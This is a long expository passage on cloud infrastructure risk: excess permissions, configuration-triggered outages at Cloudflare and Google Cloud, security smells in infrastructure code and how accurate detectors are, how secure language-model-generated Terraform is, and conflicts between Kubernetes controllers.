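Cloud providers log which permissions people and programs use, so analysts can compare what an organisation has granted with what it needs. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell security products, but *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) is by two researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It compares the code of 789 open-source applications, made up of small programs that AWS runs on demand, with the permissions in their configuration files. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

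Much of this excess was there from the start rather than added by later changes, since developers often write one broad set of permissions for a whole application. But one application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called, because the developers had either dropped the feature or never built it. The method can miss calls that a program makes through outside libraries, and so count necessary permissions as excess.

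Permissions can also widen without any action by the customer. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recall that in December 2021 AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support staff. The policy should have covered only descriptive information about customers' systems.

Vendors report larger gaps, but they measure different things:

| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
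| Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) | 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications | Workers did not use 96% of permissions over 90 days |
| Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* | Large companies' cloud accounts | 92% of identities with sensitive permissions did not use them over 90 days |
| Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) | More than 680,000 cloud identities, possibly sampled several years earlier | 99% had excessive permissions |
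| Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) | Identities that belong to programs, not people | 52% had critical excessive permissions |

An identity here is any person or program that can hold permissions. Sonrai's title misstates a share of identities as a share of permissions. Palo Alto's 99% does not distinguish an identity with one spare permission from one with thousands. Oso's figure depends heavily on people who never open an application. Among workers who did something in an application, the unused share was 83%. Oso's sample also consists of companies that already pay for access management tools, and it covers programs such as customer databases, not cloud infrastructure.

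Oso, which sells access-control software, predicts that AI agents could quickly exploit these dormant permissions if companies let them inherit employees' accounts. It is plausible that many excess permissions have done little harm so far because the people who held them had no reason to use them.

Some unused permissions are still needed. A role for restoring backups may go unused for a year and then be essential for one night. A check for permissions unused in the last 90 days would list it for removal. A team can use such lists to decide where to look, but someone still has to find out what each permission is for.

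These figures also cover a single period, so they do not show whether the excess is growing. Microsoft (2021) found that more than 90% of identities at over 150 organisations used less than 5% of their permissions, and Microsoft's later *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* put the share of permissions in use at 1%. These older figures do not establish a trend either, because the first describes most identities and the second describes all permissions.

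For several years, Datadog has tracked the age of access keys, which work like passwords for programs. Among AWS users with an active key, the share with keys more than three years old rose from 20% to 30% between 2023 and 2026. On Google Cloud the share rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period, while on Microsoft's cloud it fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13%. The data come from thousands of organisations, all of them Datadog customers.

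The rise on AWS may reflect customers creating fewer new keys rather than becoming more careless. Many are moving to logins that expire automatically, and 63% of organisations now use only a central login for people who open the AWS console, up from 55% in 2024. If teams stop creating new keys but keep the old ones, the old ones become a larger share of the total. Switching new work to expiring logins is easier than finding which forgotten programs still depend on an old key.

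## How small configuration changes lead to outages

Organisations have better records of outages than of excess access, because customers notice an outage within minutes, while an unneeded permission can go unnoticed for years. Many outage records describe two changes. The first leaves a weakness that has no effect in normal conditions. The second, which may be small and entirely correct, later creates the conditions in which the weakness matters.

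Suppose the online shop adds a database that accepts at most 100 connections at a time. Each web server holds 20 connections open, and the autoscaler may run up to four servers, so the shop needs at most 80. In April an engineer speeds up the pages by giving each server 25 connections, which raises the maximum to exactly 100. In October a colleague preparing for Christmas lets the autoscaler run five servers. Nothing goes wrong until a busy evening in December, when the fifth server starts and the database refuses its connections. An engineer looking for a recent edit that could have caused the failure will not find one, because the last relevant edit is two months old.

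### Which practices predict trouble

Networks that change often may fail more often, but they also tend to be large and complicated, which could explain the failures. In *Management Plane Analytics*, Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these effects using 17 months of records from more than 850 networks run by one large online service provider. They measured 28 features of each network and its management, such as the number of devices and the share of changes that were automated. They judged each network's health by the number of trouble tickets it received per month, excluding those for planned maintenance.

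They first calculated how much each practice reveals about the number of tickets. If *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about tickets, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty that remains once practice *X* is known, the difference is called mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

The number of devices scored highest, at 0.388, followed by the number of change events, at 0.353. A change event is a group of edits to devices in the same network, each made within five minutes of another. The complexity of each device's configuration and the number of different types of change came next.

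To test for cause, the researchers wanted pairs of networks that differed in the number of changes but matched in everything else. Exact matching produced at most 17 pairs from about 11,000 monthly records, so they used propensity scores instead. A propensity score here is the estimated probability that a network falls into the higher of two bands for the number of changes, given its other 27 features. Pairing records with similar scores produces two groups that are alike on average in those features.

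Comparing networks in the lowest of five bands of change events with those in the next band up gave 1,742 pairs. The network with more change events had more tickets in 830 pairs, fewer in 562 and the same number in 350, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Eight of the ten strongest predictors of tickets passed this test at the low end of their range. The complexity of each device's configuration did not, perhaps because it accompanies other practices that cause the problems. Comparisons among more heavily changed networks were mostly inconclusive because there were fewer such networks.

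Gember-Jacobson and colleagues also asked 51 network operators which practices mattered. The operators clearly agreed on only one, the number of change events, and the data supported them. Most thought the share of changes involving access-control lists had little effect, but this share passed the causal test. Many expected trouble from changes to middleboxes, which are devices that traffic passes through, such as firewalls and load balancers. These changes ranked 23rd of the 28 practices, possibly because most of them at this provider were simple adjustments to lists of servers.

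Some of the changes linked to tickets could be fixes rather than causes, since the study counted both in the same month and engineers often fix a fault by changing the configuration. Matching on other practices does not remove this problem. The study also could not measure operators' skill, which several survey respondents considered important. Bundling edits into fewer events, an obvious response to the findings, may add risk if the bundles are large, because the number of devices changed per event also passed the causal test.

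### Failures during maintenance at Google

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) examined all 103 reports that Google's engineers had written about major network failures over two years. Nearly 70 of the failures happened during a management operation, such as a software upgrade or a router replacement, on the part of the network that failed. About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, while Google's target for its most important traffic was a few minutes of downtime a month.

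Several of the reports describe an old weakness that a routine event exposed:

| Weakness already in place | Later event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A maintenance script handled links in an order that did not suit a newly introduced type of link | Engineers ran the script during a software upgrade | A cluster of servers lost its connection to both of Google's wide-area networks |
| The addresses of a dismantled cluster remained in the configuration and overlapped with others | A traffic-planning program processed the overlap | The program rejected its entire map of one network |
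| An operating system limited how many tasks a network controller could run at once | Operators tested a faulty link while it still carried traffic | Switches lost contact with the controller, and their attempts to reconnect reached the limit |
| Two programs could disagree about which routes were still in use | A configuration change made full routing updates much more frequent | Some traffic disappeared, and engineers needed several weeks to find the cause |

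Another failure involved a convention that few engineers knew. Google offered some internal services from several locations under the same address, and every location was supposed to advertise a path of the same length. One service broke this convention, which sent all of the company's internal name lookups to a single cluster. A reviewer who had never heard of this invariant could not have checked it.

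Maintenance may have caused fewer than two thirds of the failures, because some of the nearly 70 that happened during an operation could have had another cause. These figures are also not enough to calculate a failure rate per operation. Google scheduled 58 operations in a typical week, but that count leaves out some automated ones, and engineers wrote reports only about kinds of failure they had not seen before.

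Govindan and colleagues argued that continuous small changes, combined with precautions such as testing on a few devices first, had made Google's network more reliable even as it grew. A team that rarely changes its system may postpone upgrades until it has to make many at once.

### How many outages come from changes

Engineers often repeat a figure from Google that changes cause roughly 70% of outages in its live systems. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and adds one that is harder to find, the share of changes that cause trouble. Of 175,000 changes at the Dutch bank ING in the year to October 2023, staff linked about 2.4% to an incident in the bank's two most serious categories.

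Changes can cause most outages even if about 98 changes in 100 cause none. At ING's rate, 200 changes a week would cause about five serious incidents. The true rate at ING may be higher, because staff under pressure to restore a service do not always record which change broke it.

The newest broad survey, from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, gives lower figures than Google's. In *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), 41% of 122 respondents named configuration or change-management failures as a common cause of their network outages, down nine percentage points from a year earlier. For outages of computer systems and software, 51% of 74 respondents named configuration or change-management failures, and 53% named software or firmware faults. Each respondent could choose up to three causes, so these are shares of organisations, not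 of outages. In a separate survey of data-centre operators, 45% attributed their most recent serious outage to electrical power.

How a study defines a change-related outage also affects its result. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) classifies incidents by how engineers resolved them. Engineers resolved 15.2% by returning to an earlier version and 13.0% by correcting or adjusting configuration. These figures may leave out incidents that began with a change but were resolved another way, and they include some in which engineers raised a limit because demand had grown.

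### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Its servers recognise bots using a machine-learning model and a file listing the model's features, the traits of each request that it uses as input. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so the filter can keep up with attackers.

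*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), by the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, traces the failure to a database permission change at 11:05 UTC. Engineers wanted queries to run under individual users' accounts instead of a shared one, to control access more precisely. Users already had implicit access to a second set of underlying tables. The change made this access explicit, which let users see descriptions of those tables too.

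The query that built the feature file asked for all columns of a table with a certain name, but did not specify which database to look in. Before the change it found one set of columns. Afterwards it also found the underlying tables, and the file filled with duplicate rows. The proxy software that handles customers' traffic reserved memory for at most 200 features, while the normal file had about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the software stopped with an error it had no code to handle. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so some customers' rules blocked genuine visitors. (Prince says that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the rest.)

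Engineers were changing the permissions gradually across the database cluster, which made the fault harder to diagnose. A query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the cluster, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well. At 14:24 they stopped generating new files, and by 14:30 a known good file had restored most traffic. All services were back by 17:06.

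Cloudflare rolled out the permission change gradually, but the file it altered reached the whole network within minutes. A staged rollout of the file might have limited the damage. On 5 December, a second outage affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, and the company then began a company-wide programme to contain such errors (Cloudflare, 2025).

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

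Google's outage began with code that had been in place for two weeks. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, engineers added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May. They released it one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy entry. No such entry existed yet, so the rollout finished without testing that part.

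On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, someone added a policy entry with blank fields that should have contained values. Google copied it to every region within seconds, because quotas apply worldwide. In each region, Service Control read the entry, tried to use a missing value and crashed. It then restarted, read the same entry and crashed again.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an emergency switch to turn off the new check, and within 40 minutes they had applied it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Random delays between retries would have spread out the load, but the programs did not use them. This second weakness had no effect until the first one made everything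 restart at once.

The outage also took down the system Google uses to post incident reports, so the first report appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it too.

### How far accumulation explains these outages

An investigator can describe almost any failure as a weakness followed by a trigger, so this pattern does not prove that many small changes had made a system fragile. Google's outage was essentially one programming error exposed by bad data. The bad data would have had the same effect even if nothing else had changed since 29 May.

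Cloudflare's outage is a better example of accumulated change. The query, the 200-feature limit and the permissions had worked together until engineers changed the permissions, and the failure depended on all three. But the missing error handling was a separate fault, and fixing it could have kept traffic flowing. Neither company's report describes configuration drift in the narrow sense, so drift detection would probably not have prevented either outage.

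A more recent outage in London, like the exposure of the shop's test server, required three conditions. Google Cloud's data centre there had two electricity feeds and backup generators (Google Cloud, 2026). The program that started the generators checked for voltage on either feed, but not whether the feed's circuit breaker was closed. In October 2026, after a generator test revealed a problem, staff opened the breaker on the second feed for repairs. Six days after the test, an underground cable fault cut off the first feed. The program detected voltage on the disconnected second feed and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes, and customers had problems for about six hours. The misconfigured program had been harmless while both breakers were closed, and opening one was safe as long as the other feed worked.

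A setting can also become faulty without anyone editing it. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) traces an outage at the discussion site Reddit to a configuration value in Kubernetes, the system Reddit used to run programs across many machines. The value contained the word "master", which became obsolete with version 1.24 of Kubernetes. A conflict between automated programs, rather than a new edit by an engineer, triggered the AWS outage of October 2025.

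Safeguards can go out of date in the same way. At Meta, automated health checks watch each deployment and can stop or reverse it. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) found that services change daily while their checks often stay the same, so more and more checks no longer measure what they were meant to. A company can therefore lose protection against bad changes even if it removes no checks.

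More changes bring more failures even if the risk per change stays constant, so an increase in risk per change would be stronger evidence for accumulation. Neither *Management Plane Analytics* nor *Evolve or Die* measures whether that risk increases.

Public outage reports are a poor source for such a measurement, because companies mostly explain their largest failures. The Uptime Institute rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor" compared with its other sources. Some companies also publish far more reports than others. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 incident reports from five cloud systems, and 429 of them come from Atlassian. Weaknesses that engineers found and fixed in time rarely appear in such collections, so the reports cannot show how often a hidden weakness leads to an outage.

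Outages lead to more configuration changes. At Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that changes made in response to incidents were 4.6 times as likely as other changes to target server configuration. Many of these changes fix a weakness, but hurried ones can introduce another. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who had approved emergency routing changes, whether anyone had set up new services "just for now", and whether there was a plan to undo them.

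## Security smells and defects in infrastructure code written by people and by language models

Engineers can spot some dangerous settings in infrastructure code, such as a password typed into a file, before a tool applies the code. Researchers call a recurring pattern of this kind a security smell because it signals a possible weakness without proving that one exists. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to do harm, and telling a smell from a vulnerability requires knowledge of the surrounding system. Rahman and Williams (2020) point out in *A Different Kind of Smell* that a password in a file matters only if someone can log in with it.

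### How a detector recognises a smell

A detector first parses a file into labelled parts, such as comments, variables and settings. It then tests each part against a list of rules. *GLITCH* (Saavedra and Ferreira, 2022) presents such a detector for Puppet, Chef and a similar tool called Ansible. The table gives simplified versions of five of its rules, with lines that might appear in the online shop's files.

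| Smell | Example | What the rule looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | `db_password = "winter-sale"` | A name containing a word such as "password", with a fixed value |
| Excessive privilege | `user = "root"` | A user setting fixed to "admin" or "root" |
| Unrestricted address | `bind_address = "0.0.0.0"` | The address 0.0.0.0, which can allow connections from any network |
| Missing encryption | `url = "http://payments.example"` | A web address that starts with "http" instead of "https" |
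| Weak hash | `password_hash = "md5"` | The name of an outdated algorithm, such as MD5 or SHA-1 |

A hash algorithm turns a password into a code that should be hard to reverse, but attackers know how to defeat the two older algorithms.

The full rule for a hard-coded secret, where *x* is one part of the file, is:

(isAttribute(*x*) ∨ isVariable(*x*)) ∧ (isPassword(*x*.name) ∨ isSecret(*x*.name) ∨ isUser(*x*.name)) ∧ ¬*x*.has_variable

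The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The first bracket requires *x* to be a setting or a variable. The second requires its name to suggest a password, another secret or a user name. The last term requires the value to be fixed text, with no reference to another variable. The shop's `db_password` line meets all three conditions. If the line fetched the password from a variable, the detector would not flag it.

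The detector applies these rules to each part of a file separately, so it can report an open port or a broad permission but not a dangerous combination of the two.

### Smells in code written by people

Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019), in *The Seven Sins*, read 1,726 Puppet scripts and sorted the insecure patterns into seven smells. Besides the five in the table, these were empty passwords and comments such as "TODO" or "FIXME", which may show an attacker where the work is unfinished. They then built a detector called SLIC and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories. SLIC reported 21,201 smells, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. Hard-coded secrets had a median lifetime of 20 months and a maximum of 98. The repository keeps every old version of a file, so the team has to change an exposed secret as well as delete the line.

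*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to two more languages. The team read 1,956 scripts and added two smells, downloading files without checking whether they have been altered and writing conditional code that does not handle unexpected values. Two of the researchers read the scripts independently and had to settle differences over what counted as a smell. For Ansible, one had identified four smells and the other six. The team's detector, SLAC, reported 46,600 instances of smells in 50,323 scripts.

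In each study, the researchers sent developers 1,000 reports about randomly chosen smells. Developers answered 212 of the Puppet reports and accepted 148. They answered 94 of the Ansible and Chef reports and agreed with 65. Rahman and Williams later gave a slightly lower rate for Puppet, 63.4% of 104. About two thirds of the answers were favourable, but most reports got no answer, and developers who reply to a security report may care more about security than those who don't.

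Later counts used larger collections:

| Source | Language | Scripts | Smells reported | Scripts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Williams | Ansible | 14,253 | 18,353 | 25–30% |
| Rahman and Williams | Chef | 36,070 | 28,247 | 21–30% |
| Rahman and Williams | Puppet | 10,774 | 17,756 | 29–33% |
| Saavedra and Ferreira | Ansible | 108,509 | 76,015 | 20% |
| Saavedra and Ferreira | Chef | 70,939 | 19,455 | 10% |
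| Saavedra and Ferreira | Puppet | 17,307 | 18,151 | 28–40% |

The ranges cover repositories from different sources. The two figures for Chef differ mainly because they come from different collections of scripts. When Saavedra and Ferreira ran SLAC on their Chef collection, it flagged 11% of the scripts, close to the 10% that their own detector flagged.

Hard-coded secrets were the most common smell in every collection, but the category is broad. In Rahman and Williams's Ansible scripts, 56% of these "secrets" were keys, 37% were user names and only 7% were passwords, compared with 44% passwords in Chef.

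The "Gang of Eight" taxonomy from 2020 divides defects in Puppet code into eight categories, including wrong configuration data, idempotency faults and security faults. Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the categories also fit newer tools that let engineers describe infrastructure in general-purpose programming languages. They read 3,364 defect-related commits (recorded edits) from 285 open-source repositories and arrived at the same eight categories. Security defects were infrequent but persistent across projects. This is consistent with the high smell counts, because the taxonomy covers faults that developers recognised and recorded, and a smell can stay in a file for years without anyone treating it as a fault.

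### How often detectors are right

The smell counts depend on the detectors' precision, the share of their warnings that are correct. SLIC's developers had reported a precision of 99%. Reis, Abreu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Practitioners’ Feedback to Improve a Security Linter*, tested it on new Puppet scripts. Two of the researchers checked 502 warnings. They judged 64% correct in a sample that matched the usual mix of smells and 55% in a sample with equal numbers of each smell. The team then asked maintainers of open-source projects, who gave usable replies on 298 warnings and accepted 83 of them (28%).

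Many of the false alarms came from rules that matched words without regard to context. For example, SLIC flagged a line that stored a file's MD5 checksum as if it were weak encryption. It also flagged a sentence in a description field because it mentioned 0.0.0.0. The maintainers accepted one of the 73 warnings about unencrypted web addresses.

The 28% is hard to reconcile with the original Puppet study, in which developers accepted roughly two thirds of the reports from the same detector. The way the researchers asked may have mattered. The original team wrote one report per smell, while Reis and colleagues put about nine warnings into each message, and a maintainer who sees several silly warnings may dismiss the rest. Maintainers know how their code works, but they also have a reason to reject reports that would make work for them.

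Saavedra and Ferreira had three people mark the smells in about 80 scripts per language. Of the lines that at least one person marked, all three agreed on only 13% in Ansible, 20% in Chef and 17% in Puppet. The researchers tested the detectors against the answers that at least two people shared. Their own detector had an average precision of 77% for Ansible and Chef and 68% for Puppet, which matched or beat the older tools in the configurations they tried. However, its precision was only 42% in Ansible, 20% in Chef and 14% in Puppet for hard-coded secrets, which are the most common smell in the published counts and the one that detectors most often report wrongly.

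Reis and colleagues improved SLIC's rules with feedback from 131 practitioners and reached a precision of 83%. Their version ignores well-known default user names and lets each team list the addresses it trusts. *IntelliSA* (2026) describes a detector that combines fixed rules with a neural network.

General-purpose language models can also look for smells. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 430 Ansible and Puppet files from GitHub. GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini found 51% when asked only to analyse the code from a security perspective. Both found at least 67% when given step-by-step instructions.

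### Terraform and Kubernetes files

Most of this early research concerned tools that configure servers, whereas the shop's firewall rule, bucket and role are in Terraform. Engineers can check Terraform and Kubernetes files with scanners such as Checkov and Trivy, which compare each resource with long lists of recommended settings. Reis and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Palo Alto Networks that classed 42% of CloudFormation templates, 22% of Terraform templates and 9% of Kubernetes files as vulnerable. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) cites later academic work that found widespread violations of recommended practice in Terraform code.

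In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 634 human-written templates, mostly for Terraform and CloudFormation. The scanners reported an average of 2.66 problems per declared resource. The median was 1.00, so a minority of files with many problems raised the average.

### Four tests for generated code

Code from a language model can pass some of these tests and fail others: whether it parses (the tool accepts it as well-formed), whether it deploys (the provider creates everything in it), whether it does what the user asked, and whether it is secure. A benchmark that covers only one of them gives little information about the others.

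Early work focused on whether the code did what the user asked. IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, contains 458 Terraform tasks and uses policy as code to check each answer against the request. Vargas and colleagues report that three small open models, CodeLlama, Magicoder and WizardCoder, solved 2.0%, 7.6% and 8.9% of the tasks on the first attempt.

Vargas and colleagues gave seven models 17 of those tasks, all involving storage, encryption keys or private networks on AWS. Each task had six versions, with three levels of security instruction, each with or without a secure example. Every model answered each version five times, for a total of 510 answers per model. The table shows four of the seven models, and its two security columns cover only the prompts with the most detailed security instructions.

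| Model | Well-formed files | Well-formed files that passed a Terraform plan | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

WizardCoder wrote well-formed files almost as often as the much larger commercial models, but almost none of its well-formed files passed either scanner. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of well-formed files but the lowest share that passed the plan.

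A passed plan does not prove that the code would deploy, because a plan creates nothing. A failed plan can also overstate the problem, since 346 of the 413 failures occurred because a file declared an input without giving it a value, which a user could supply in a few seconds. Vargas and colleagues did not test whether the files did what the prompts asked. They also scanned only the well-formed files, so a model that produced nothing usable for a difficult encryption task was not penalized on security.

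Shaw also found no clear relationship between the share of valid files and the number of security findings per resource across 12 model configurations (*r* = 0.158, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

### Whether models write worse code than people

Unusually, Shaw ran the same scanners on code written by models and by people. The 12 model configurations came from six companies and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received 100 tasks, and together they produced 1,196 of the 1,200 possible files. Most of these files failed a validity check. The pass rate was between 27% and 35% for each commercial model and between 5% and 8% for the three small open models.

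Comparing the totals would have been misleading, because the models wrote much longer files. Shaw therefore used a density:

density = scanner findings ÷ declared resources

Density, the number of findings per resource, falls as files get longer. Human files averaged 4.51 findings per resource when they had one resource and 1.10 when they had twenty or more. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size and found that every configuration had between 3.2 and 3.9 times the human density. The gap was widest for files with one resource, at 4.9 times. It fell to 1.4 times for files with at least twenty, where the difference could be due to chance. Shaw concludes that reviewers may be looking in the wrong place, since people tend to check short files less carefully.

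The exact size of this gap is doubtful. The first version of the paper described the tasks as purely functional, but an outside researcher, Lokesh Chauhan, found that most of them specified a security setting. By Shaw's revised count, 52 of the 100 tasks specified something insecure, such as a server with an open administrators' port, so a model that complied was following instructions. With those tasks excluded, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human density. Only 15 tasks did not mention security, which is too few to show what models do by default.

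The human files were also not answers to the same tasks, and many were published examples, which may be simpler or tidier than a company's working code. Shaw's program also undercounted the resources in the models' CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, which inflated their findings per resource and may have widened the gap for files that seemed to contain one resource. For Terraform, where the count was most reliable, models averaged 4.60 findings per resource and people 2.75. But the models' Terraform files were about ten times as long, which would normally lower their average, so a fair comparison would probably show a larger gap.

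These models therefore probably wrote code with more scanner findings than people did, but "three and a half times" is too exact. The models also had no reviewer and no scanner to run. In practice, an agent might have both, although maintainers on GitHub have merged most of the infrastructure changes that agents proposed.

### Security instructions and scanner feedback

Telling a model which security measures to include can make its code much more likely to pass a security scan. In tests by Vargas and colleagues, almost no code passed when the prompt did not mention security. Claude Opus 4's code passed Trivy in 4 of 134 cases with such prompts, in 102 with general advice to encrypt data and block public access, and in 124 with a detailed list of required settings.

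That detailed list named the scanners' own checks, so the last result partly measures whether a model can follow a list. GPT-5.4 passed Trivy 51 times with the general advice but only 24 times with the detailed list, because it attempted more elaborate encryption and connected the parts incorrectly. The four small models hardly improved.

Asking a model to write secure code helps much less when the task itself calls for an insecure pattern. Firouzi and colleagues wrote 89 requests based on insecure patterns from real projects, such as a request to protect passwords with SHA-1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fully secure answers to 7% of them. Adding an instruction to write secure code raised GPT-4o's share to 17% and Gemini's to 8%. The instruction also reduced the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained a smell and no warning about it from 75% to 44%. A user who knew that SHA-1 is weak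 would not have asked for it, so a warning might be more useful than silently using it or silently replacing it.

Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason before answering, using its built-in extended thinking, reduced findings per resource by 13% on Shaw's simpler tasks. An instruction to think step by step had no measurable effect. Extended thinking made up less than 1% of the model's output, so the test provides little evidence of what longer reasoning could achieve.

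Vargas and colleagues also returned the scanners' findings to the models and asked for one revision. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, and Claude Opus 4's on Checkov from 8.5% to 20.8%. The before and after rates cover different sets of files, because the later rates exclude files that had already passed both scanners. Some of the apparent gains also came with a loss of working code. WizardCoder's pass rate on Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42.1%, but its well-formed files fell from 397 to 171.

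Repeated feedback doesn't necessarily make the code secure. Vargas and colleagues cite DPIaC-Eval, a 2025 benchmark for CloudFormation, in which only 8.4% of the code met the benchmark's security standard after several rounds of feedback. Models have improved since then, and none of these tests covers the newest ones.

### How one flaw reaches many systems

People usually build infrastructure code from modules, which are ready-made packages of code for common jobs, and from examples copied from documentation or question-and-answer sites. Reis and colleagues found a module from the makers of Puppet that set the user name "admin" for several services. Every organisation that installs such a module and keeps its defaults gets the same setting. Firouzi and colleagues collected 169 insecure snippets from the programming site Stack Overflow, 108 of which contained hard-coded secrets.

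The advantage of a shared module is that its maintainers can fix it once and publish the fix. A pasted snippet has no link to its source, so someone has to find and fix each copy. Code from a language model is more like the snippet. If a model leaves the same protection out of a thousand companies' files, releasing an improved model will not fix those files.

A study by Vargas and colleagues gives direct evidence that models copy an example's form along with its content. When the researchers added a secure sample file to the prompt, each of the three large commercial models produced 37 to 52 fewer files, out of 255, that passed Terraform's plan step. The sample declared inputs without values, and the models did the same. Several models also wrote settings in a form that AWS's Terraform plugin had dropped some versions earlier, which suggests that they had learned from old code. Both faults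 cause visible failures, but code with a copied security flaw would usually run without error.

It is less certain whether models inherit security flaws from public code in the same way. Shaw suspects that they do, since public repositories contain many permissive settings and models from six companies had similar results. That is plausible, but all the models were also given the same tasks, half of them requests for something insecure, and their answers were checked with the same three scanners. Either fact could make their scores similar. A better test would trace a particular flaw from the training data to a model's answers.

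### What a count of smells leaves out

Scanners count very different problems as failures. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, a file had to pass every AWS check to pass Checkov. The check that models failed most often required a storage bucket to send a notification when its contents change, and the second most often failed check required a copy of the bucket in another region. Both can be worthwhile, but omitting them does not give an intruder access. Among Shaw's findings that had a severity rating, 18% were high or critical and half were low or informational.

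None of these studies tried to attack a running system. A hard-coded password may belong to a test database deleted years ago, and an unencrypted connection may never leave one machine. Security specialists also disagree about what matters. When Shaw asked three of them whether a task involved a meaningful security decision, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

A low count of findings can also mislead. Phi-3, a small model in Shaw's comparison, had the fewest findings because it wrote almost no usable infrastructure, and the few resources it did declare had the highest rate of problems. Even a file with no findings may have problems that no one has written a check for.

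In the shop, a scanner would probably have flagged the February change that opened the test server's port 8443 to the internet. The developer could have explained that the server held no customer data, and the team could reasonably have suppressed the warning. The two May changes, a narrow permission to read one bucket and a link between two company networks, might not have matched any rule. With the only relevant warning suppressed since February, the scanner would then have reported nothing on the day the invoices became readable from outside.

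## Automated controllers that act on the same infrastructure

Controllers keep changing the live system after a tool has applied the infrastructure code, even if nobody edits the files again. Suppose the online shop ran on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. One controller would keep the right number of copies of the web program running, another would choose a machine for each copy, and others would attach storage. Companies and open-source projects have written thousands more for particular databases and services. Two controllers can damage the system through their combined changes even when each works correctly.

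### How a control loop works

A controller continuously repeats Burgess's convergent operation. It observes the live state, compares it with the goal, and acts to reduce any difference. If the goal is four copies of the web program and only three are running, the controller starts one. On its next pass it finds four and does nothing.

Kubernetes controllers mostly coordinate through a shared database that describes everything in the cluster. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of installing ZooKeeper, a program that helps other programs coordinate. The user writes a short description of the installation into the database. A ZooKeeper controller reads this description and writes a more detailed one, which a built-in controller uses to create the copies of ZooKeeper and their storage. If a controller crashes, its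 replacement can read the database and continue. Keeping the full history of changes would take too many resources, so a controller must be able to determine what to do from the current state alone.

This design makes it easy to add controllers, but nothing in it defines a goal for the cluster as a whole, as Liu, Lim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kivi*. Different teams may configure different controllers, each with its own goal.

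### How working controllers interfere with each other

Two controllers may be configured with opposite goals for the same setting. Liu and colleagues describe a cluster of five machines running ten copies of a program. The scheduler, which places each new copy, favored one type of machine and treated an even spread as desirable but optional. The descheduler, which removes badly placed copies, enforced the even spread strictly. It removed some copies, a third controller replaced them to keep the total at ten, and the scheduler put the replacements where the old ones had been, so the cycle repeated endlessly.

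A controller may also act on outdated information. For speed, controllers usually read a local copy of the cluster's state, which can be seconds or minutes old. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a user deleted a MongoDB database and then created a new one with the same name. The controller reconnected to a server whose data was out of date and read the old deletion mark again. Because it identified databases only by name, it deleted the new database along with its storage. Comparing unique identifiers as well as names would have prevented this.

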